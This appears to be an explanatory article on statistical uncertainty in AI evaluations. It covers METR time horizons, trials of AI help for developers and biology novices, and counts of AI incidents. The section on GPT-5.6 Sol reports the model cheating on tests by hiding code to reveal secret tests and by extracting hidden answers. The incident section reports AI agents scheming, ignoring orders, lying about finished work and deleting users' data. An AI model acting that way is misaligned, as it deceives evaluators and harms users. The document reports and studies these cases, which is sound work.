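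METR used a paired test when it moved its evaluations to different software. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) on the old software and 78 minutes (39 to 150) on the new. The intervals overlap almost completely, yet a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 scored significantly higher on the old software. Two different models probably have less in common than one model tested twice, so pairing may help less when comparing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5. In a note for METR, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper says he expects error bars for comparisons between models to be only "a bit smaller" than those for single models. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

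### A clear trend through uncertain points

The rate of progress in the same table is much more certain. METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. This is about sevenfold growth a year, with an interval from about fivefold to elevenfold, which is far from no growth.

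The trend is much clearer than the difference between neighbouring models, as the two ends of the series show. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9). Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months later with a horizon 91 times as long. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that ratio runs from about 33 to 256. This is about as wide, in proportion, as the interval for the ratio between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But even a 33-fold increase is five doublings, so the doubling time estimated from these two models alone is between about four and six and a half months.

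Errors that affect every model equally also matter little for the trend. METR notes that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would make average task lengths about 25% longer. If that lengthened every horizon by a quarter, the slope would stay the same. An error confined to long tasks is more serious, since only recent models can do them. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. If researchers have misjudged the length of the others, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be unreal.

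The interval for the doubling time also omits uncertainty from the choice of models, because METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts but keeps the models fixed. Starting the fitted line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time from 131 to 89 days, but METR's table gives no interval for the 89-day figure. This evidence doesn't justify calling the drop a statistically significant acceleration, although the acceleration may well be real.

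Another fitted figure also depends on which AI models are included. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval excludes 1, which would mean no change in speed. But the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress otherwise. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models, which probably belong in the estimate, but outsiders can't test them.

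### Which kind of curve the trend follows

A doubling time assumes exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, tested that assumption against three alternatives. It used a statistical model from educational testing that assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each task, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

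With exponential growth, the reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's 131 days. But two accelerating curves and one that levels off fit the data about equally well. The curves have similar pasts and very different futures. These are the 95% credible intervals for when the 50% horizon will reach a given length:

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
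|---|---|---|
| Exponential | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either length. Each row's interval assumes that the row's curve has the right shape, so a forecast that included uncertainty about the shape would need a wider interval than any single row's. All the intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the reanalysis treats people's task times as exactly known.

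A METR researcher replied that the first version used only recent models, and that the alternatives would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the fits were still about equally good. But the longer series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. That finding rules out two extreme shapes but not the milder accelerations in the table.

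The reanalysis seems right about forecasts, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of rapid growth so far. The doubling time of 131 days, with its interval, still describes how fast horizons grew between 2023 and 2025. To predict the horizon in 2030, a forecaster has to choose the shape of the curve mostly on grounds other than the past data. METR cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which changing one parameter, the rate at which doublings speed up, can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

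### Why intervals widen at the edge of the suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little under half the estimate, much as it was for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.2 times for GPT-5 and 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5.

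The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is also very flat near 50% success. With a β of 0.6, the predicted success rate falls only from 56% on 8-hour tasks to 37% on 30-hour tasks. If it were 5 points higher throughout that range, the curve would cross 50% at about 17 hours instead of 12. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so solving two more of them would raise the success rate on those tasks by about 6 points.

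None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so no results constrain the curve beyond that length. When a bootstrap round leaves out several of the long tasks that the model failed, the curve becomes even flatter and crosses 50% far beyond the last data point. The upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, and it is an extrapolation that assumes the curve keeps its logistic shape where there are no data.

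On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tracker's task suite.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the researchers could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour. They judge 15 to 40 minutes to be the probable range, but this is not a confidence interval.

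### Choices that the interval leaves out

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves, METR published a note on how much its results depend on other choices. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to those choices.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
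| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in people's times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results lowered the horizon because they made the fitted curve steeper. A steep logistic curve puts success on very easy tasks close to 100%, but AI models occasionally fail even those. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to the right and the 80% point to the left. With the failures on short tasks removed, the curve can be steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

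The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit had one slope for all AI models. The standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, and this result suggests that there is too little data to do that reliably.

About 15% of the tasks have public descriptions and solutions, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon by 40%, or almost five hours. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, but the horizon estimate still depends heavily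 on those few tasks.

The third problem is noise in the recorded task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably ones whose lengths were overestimated, so the noise tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate by how much, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The adjustment is very uncertain, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

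The note concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the published interval. That is true of each change made separately, but the estimate in the last row of the table is almost exactly at the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. Nearly all the changes also lower the estimate, so a reader who allows for them would treat 12 hours as probably too high rather than widen the interval equally on both sides.

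Horizons at 80% success are even less certain, because they depend heavily on the slope. The LessWrong reanalysis argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high, since hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks of the same length raise it. In the comments, a METR researcher compared three 80% horizons for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, and about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random.

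A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and it gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the reanalysis was counting noise in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. That is a plausible explanation for much of the gap, so the claim of a tenfold error isn't established. But 80% horizons still aren't reliable to within a factor of two.

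### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Before fitting a curve, an evaluator has to decide which attempts count as successes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

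| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and far outside the interval for the lowest. The bootstrap can't account for this difference, because every resample uses the same rule for handling cheating.

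Counting cheating as failure can underestimate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

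METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is much less independent than a horizon measured by METR would have been. The 11.3-hour figure is useful as a rough measure of what the model achieved within the rules, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the model can't do more.

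### Longer tasks and different tasks

METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

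Adding longer tasks is the right way to improve estimates for models near the suite's upper limit, since strong models will fail some of them. The new estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, down from 131 in January. The new figure is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days, so the drop isn't good evidence that progress has sped up.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would not show how well models do at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two points would cross 50% at roughly 2 hours.

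Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real workplaces. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figures cover many kinds of work and its agents may not all have used GPT-6 Astra. Both results can also be right, because METR's original tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria for success, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam's criticism is strongest against people who assume a horizon from METR's suite is the length of job they can give an AI model at work.

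## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model can do on its own. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers can run a *randomised trial*, in which they randomly choose who may use AI or which tasks people may use it on. Apart from AI access, the two groups then differ only by chance, and the error band accounts for those chance differences. But the band applies only to the people and tasks in the trial. METR's two studies of software developers show how much this limit can matter.

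### Nineteen percent longer with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had already worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

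Becker and colleagues analysed the times with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Raising *e* to the power β gives the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. Including the forecast removes much of the noise from differences in task size. It doesn't bias the result, because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

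Adjusting for the forecasts also lowered the estimate. In a simple comparison of average times, tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. After the adjustment, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

This is fairly weak evidence that AI slowed the developers down at all (p = 0.03). The interval treats each task as a separate observation, and it would include no change if it were only an eighth wider. A bootstrap that resampled developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. As with benchmark questions, the right method depends on whether the claim is about these 16 people or about developers like them.

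The evidence against the forecasts is much stronger. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had expected a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Even the developers' forecast is more than five standard errors from the estimate, so a slightly wider interval would still exclude all three. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, and put the cut at 20%.

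### Did the effect change?

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new developers recruited from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks, this time for $50 an hour.

| | Early 2025 | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
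|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR found a statistically significant slowdown in early 2025, while both follow-up intervals include zero. Determining whether the effect changed requires an interval for the change itself, not just a comparison of which results were significant.

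For the returning developers, tasks took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it. The ratio in the early study was 1.19, and 0.82/1.19 = 0.69. If all the intervals are 95% intervals, natural logarithms give

standard error, early 2025 = log(1.39/1.02) / 3.92 = 0.079

standard error, returning developers = log(1.09/0.62) / 3.92 = 0.144

standard error of the difference, if independent = √(0.079² + 0.144²) = 0.164.

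The logarithm of 0.69 is −0.37, and −0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.164 converts back to an interval of 0.50 to 0.95 for the ratio, which excludes 1 (p = 0.02). The follow-up's result therefore differs from the earlier one in AI's favour, though it doesn't establish that AI saved the returning developers any time.

The calculation assumes the errors in the two estimates are independent, which is doubtful because ten developers took part in both studies. If the same people tended to do unusually well with AI both times, the errors would be positively correlated and the interval should be narrower. With a correlation of 0.3, it would run from 0.52 to 0.91. The interval would include 1 only if the correlation were below about −0.4.

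The comparison may also be biased, because the +19% covers all 16 original developers and the six who didn't return may have been the ones AI slowed down most. The published intervals may be too narrow as estimates for developers in general, and if both were about 16% wider, the interval for the comparison would include 1. An analyst could improve on this approximation by comparing the ten returning developers' results across the two datasets, both of which METR has published.

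The new developers' result also differs from the early one (ratio 0.81, interval 0.66 to 0.98). But the new developers worked on different projects from those in the early study, and Becker and colleagues had already suggested that AI might help more on small, new projects. The results for returning and new developers are not statistically distinguishable (ratio 0.85, interval 0.63 to 1.16).

Even for the returning developers, better AI is only one possible explanation. Randomisation makes the comparison fair within each study but not between the two, because the pay, the choice of tasks and the developers' experience with AI changed along with the tools.

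### Developers and tasks that never entered the study

METR considers the follow-up data unreliable, mainly because of *selection bias*, a systematic error that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those it is meant to describe.

By late 2025, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, so METR's study is missing people who expected a lot from AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay probably made these problems worse.

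Randomisation can't correct for tasks that developers leave out of the trial. If they submit only the tasks they don't mind doing without AI, the trial can give an unbiased estimate of AI's effect on those tasks, but that estimate can still be wrong for their work as a whole.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That is true only if AI would have saved more time on the missing tasks. Developers in the early study badly misjudged AI's overall effect, but they were better at judging which tasks it suited. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast time saving grew, and disappeared on the tasks with the largest forecast savings. So METR is probably right about the direction of the bias.

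The size of the selection bias is much harder to estimate. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, but nobody measured AI's effect on the missing ones. Weighting the follow-up's two groups by their precision gives a combined change in completion time of −6%, with an interval from −16% to +5%. If −6% were right for the submitted tasks, and developers had held back one task in ten on which AI would have halved the time, the average change over all their tasks would be −12%, which is still inside the interval.

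With ten times as many tasks chosen in the same way, the interval would narrow to about −10% to −3% and exclude the true value. If developers had held back one task in four, the true change would be −20%, and even the current, wider interval would exclude it.

Selection probably hides time savings, so it makes the lower end of each interval less reliable than the upper end. For the new developers, the lower end of −15% is a poor limit on how much time AI could save, but the upper end of +9% is a more believable limit on how much time it could add.

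Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This can bias the comparison even among submitted tasks. If developers mostly abandoned long tasks, for example, the average time without AI would be too short. In the early study, by contrast, developers failed to complete 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it. Some developers in the follow-up also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and the times they reported could be too long or too short.

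A better study has to change who takes part or how tasks are chosen. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding any back but would be less realistic because they would not be working on their own projects. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce selection among tasks, but it would probably discourage even more developers who like AI from taking part, and the estimate would be less precise.

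### Two wrong summaries

Commentators have misreported the follow-up in both directions. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only 10 of the 57 developers, its confidence interval includes zero, and METR warned that the data were unreliable.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, makes the opposite mistake by reporting that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The estimate went from +19% to −18%, and the interval for the change excludes zero. The blog post is also slightly wrong to say that METR "couldn't complete" the experiment. METR gathered data on more than 800 tasks and published estimates, but it doesn't trust them as a measure of AI's real effect.

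AI probably helped these developers more in late 2025 than in early 2025, but the trial didn't show whether it saved them time overall. The selection problem makes a real saving more likely than the raw results suggest.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A biology trial published in the same month had a different weakness. Very few people in either group succeeded.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one group of 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The *primary endpoint*, the main outcome the researchers committed to in advance, was completing all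 three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The Wilson intervals are 2.0% to 12.6% with models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. Newcombe's method, which also suits the small cyber tests, combines them into an interval for the difference. In percentage points,

difference = 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4

lower end = −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9

upper end = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9.

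The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no effect, a moderate fall or a moderate rise in the completion rate.

Whether the trial rules out a large benefit depends on whether the reader uses the difference in success rates or their ratio. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a separate group of experts and forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The interval for the difference excludes rises of these sizes, about 22 and 15 percentage points. But the interval for the ratio includes both of the corresponding ratios, 2.15 and 2.25. Far fewer people succeeded without models than either group had expected, so even a doubling would have added only a few points.

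The trial is therefore good evidence that the models don't help an extra 10 in every 100 such novices to finish. It doesn't show whether the models doubled the number who finished, left it unchanged or reduced it. A doubling could matter a great deal across a large population of novices, even if the success rate stayed low.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. Their conclusion is reasonable if a rise of less than 7 points isn't substantial, but they didn't set a margin in advance. The result would have met a margin of 10 points but not one of 5.

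The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect with a success rate this low. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. A similar trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. More data of the same kind would help here, unlike in METR's follow-up.

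Even a much larger trial of those models couldn't show how much newer ones help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems, and the interval doesn't account for progress since mid-2025.

### Primary and post-hoc results

The biology trial also produced several larger estimates of the models' benefit:

| Outcome | Ratio, with models to without | 95% interval |
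|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, primary analysis | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, post-hoc model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, post-hoc model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |

A *post-hoc* analysis is one that researchers choose after seeing the data. Because only nine people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks, with an allowance for differences in participants' skill. Its intervals are credible intervals. (Two rows share the upper end of 2.62 by coincidence, since they concern different outcomes.)

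The two estimates for the core tasks point in opposite directions, but they don't conflict, because the primary interval contains the entire post-hoc interval. The post-hoc model's interval is much narrower because the model uses far more data. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, which raised the pooled estimates. If the tasks are similar enough to pool, 1.42 is a useful estimate of the benefit on a typical task. Under the post-hoc model, the probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

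The post-hoc estimate shouldn't replace the primary result, because it answers a different question and its interval is also consistent with no effect. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results may unintentionally settle on one that finds an effect. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling the analysis as post-hoc and checking other models, which gave similar pooled estimates, but a reader can't know which analysis they would have run if the results had looked different.

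Some late changes to a trial don't create this problem. Hong and colleagues switched to an exact test when successes turned out to be rare, and they relaxed the success criterion for one task after the laboratory work had ended. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour either group.

The statistical significance of the cell culture result also depends on which participants are analysed. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second comparison is statistically significant but less trustworthy, because it selects participants by attendance, which was not randomised and which access to the models could have affected.

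Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and a Bonferroni correction would raise its p-value from 0.025 to 0.10. Hong and colleagues made no correction because each task tests a separate skill, but a reader who picks out cell culture as the best result needs the correction. People with models also finished this task about six days earlier (interval 1 to 11 days), which is some further evidence of a benefit.

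The researchers also split four of the tasks into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the group without got at least that far. As with the steps in the cyber ranges, these are far from 22 independent results, especially as the same people worked on all the tasks. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81 to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This suggests that AI helped, but each task's 95% credible interval still includes the possibility of no effect.

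### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

Another trial found a much clearer benefit for novices working on biology problems at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports that novices with access were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

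That figure is an *odds ratio*, which divides one group's odds of a right answer by the other's. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On either measure, the interval is far from no effect. The benefit didn't appear on every test. On a virology test with long written answers, novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

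Odds ratios also allow a direct comparison with the laboratory trial, whose primary endpoint has an odds ratio of 0.78, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3. Dividing the computer-based trial's odds ratio of 4.16 by 0.78 gives 5.3, with an interval from about 1.3 to 22. The benefit was therefore probably larger in the computer-based trial, but how much larger is very uncertain. The difference could have causes other than the practical difficulty of laboratory work, because the trials had different participants and completing three long tasks over eight weeks is a very different test from answering questions.

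## Incident counts

In August 2026, news outlets reported that AI systems were defying their users in record numbers. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's number. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from AISI. Incident counts need an error band even though they don't come from a sample of questions. The band shows that July's rise over June was too large to be luck, but it is much less certain that July set a record.

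### The error in a complete count

Suppose a company's AI agents wrongly deleted customers' files 25 times last month, and the company found every case. The count is exact for that month, but most readers want to use it for purposes such as judging how risky the agents are or whether a new version made things worse. Those judgments depend on the underlying rate of wrongful deletions, which the count only estimates. The same agents with the same customers could easily have deleted files 20 or 31 times, because each deletion depended partly on luck, such as whether somebody gave an ambiguous instruction.

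If customers used the agents *n* times, and each use had probability *p* of a deletion, the count has variance *np*(1 − *p*), just as a total of test scores does. Deletions are rare, so 1 − *p* is almost 1 and the variance is almost exactly *np*, which is the expected count. A count that behaves like this has a *Poisson distribution*, and for an observed count *N*,

standard error = √N.

For 25 deletions, the standard error is √25 = 5, and the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 35. The formula doesn't require *n* and *p* separately, which is useful because outsiders rarely know how often people use an AI system.

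The bell curve fits small counts badly, so an exact interval, similar to the Clopper–Pearson interval, is better. Its lower end is the expected count at which *N* or more incidents would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the expected count at which *N* or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

| Incidents counted | Exact 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
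| 25 | 16 to 37 |
| 65 | 50 to 83 |
| 319 | 285 to 356 |

(The rule of three gives 3 instead of 3.7 for a count of zero because it is one-sided.)

### Comparing two counts

As a proportion of the count, the standard error is √N/N, or 1/√N. On a logarithmic scale, proportional errors become ordinary errors and a ratio becomes a difference, so for two independent counts *a* and *b*,

standard error of log(a/b) = √(1/a + 1/b).

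The Observatory counted 65 incidents from 12 October to 12 November 2025 and 319 from 9 February to 12 March 2026. Both periods have 32 days. The ratio is 4.9, its logarithm is 1.59, and

standard error = √(1/319 + 1/65) = 0.136.

The interval 1.59 ± 1.96 × 0.136 converts back to a ratio between 3.8 and 6.4. The smaller count contributes most of the error, since 1/65 is about five times 1/319.

Small databases can detect only large changes in the incident rate. If a database records about 20 incidents a month, the true rate must slightly more than double before a comparison of two months has an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

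### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The two counts come from Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct orders or lying about finished work. Their data come from X, formerly Twitter, where users post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. The pipeline has four stages:

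1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word connected with scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts with no sign of scheming and kept 183,420. Its instructions told it to keep borderline cases.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including the images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes scheming-related behaviour more plausible than a mundane error, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Outside experiments, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
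4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. A slightly stricter or more lenient grader could therefore change the total a lot. The ratio between two months' counts is more reliable, as long as the grader is equally strict in both.

To check the grader, the researchers compared two experts' scores for 52 posts with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with a weighted *kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models.

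This doesn't show that the model grades better than a person. An average of two experts is less noisy than either expert alone, so it is easier to agree with. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also slightly inflates the winner's score. More importantly, the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, whereas only about 1 in 200 posts in the real data passed the threshold. With so few genuine cases, even a tiny error rate matters. If the grader wrongly accepted just 0.1% of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 that passed would be false positives.

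A constant false-positive rate would make the growth look smaller than it was. The number of posts reaching the grader rose from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last. Ignoring duplicates, if the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of these posts, about 31 of the 65 early incidents and 53 of the 319 late ones would be false, and the true ratio would be 7.8 rather than 4.9. Missed incidents would not change the ratio if the grader missed the same share each month. The growth estimate is most at risk if the error rate changes, for example because later screenshots show more of what an agent did and so score higher for the same behaviour.

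Merging duplicate posts can combine separate incidents or leave one incident counted more than once. The software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days and had at least slightly similar wording. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this review manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so it is unclear how much of the checking people did. The review separated six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data that the software had combined. It also split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, although by their own descriptions two of those posts repeat earlier ones and another is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The overcount is at most three in 698, but the total does depend on judgement.

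### Incidents that come in clusters

The Poisson interval assumes that incidents happen independently. One faulty update can cause dozens of failures in a day, and then the interval is too narrow.

Suppose that incidents always arrive in groups of *m*. The number of groups has a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its expected value. The number of incidents is *m* times the number of groups, so its expected value is *m* times as large and its variance is *m*² times as large. The variance of the incident count is therefore *m* times what the Poisson formula gives, and the interval should be √*m* times as wide. If the groups differ in size, the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes replaces *m* in both results.

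One incident, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the Observatory's 895 posts. Without merging, that cluster makes the variance of the post count about 15 times as large as the Poisson formula implies, so an interval for the count would have to be nearly four times as wide.

After merging, much less clustering remained. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the variance of daily incident counts around their trend was 1.80 times the Poisson value. Multiplying the standard error by √1.80, or 1.34, widens the interval for the 4.9-fold rise from 3.8–6.4 to 3.4–7.0. This factor is probably too small for monthly totals, because a problem that lasts for weeks, such as a wave of failures after the release of a new agent, raises the counts on many days. But the variance would have to be about 36 times the Poisson value for the interval to include no change.

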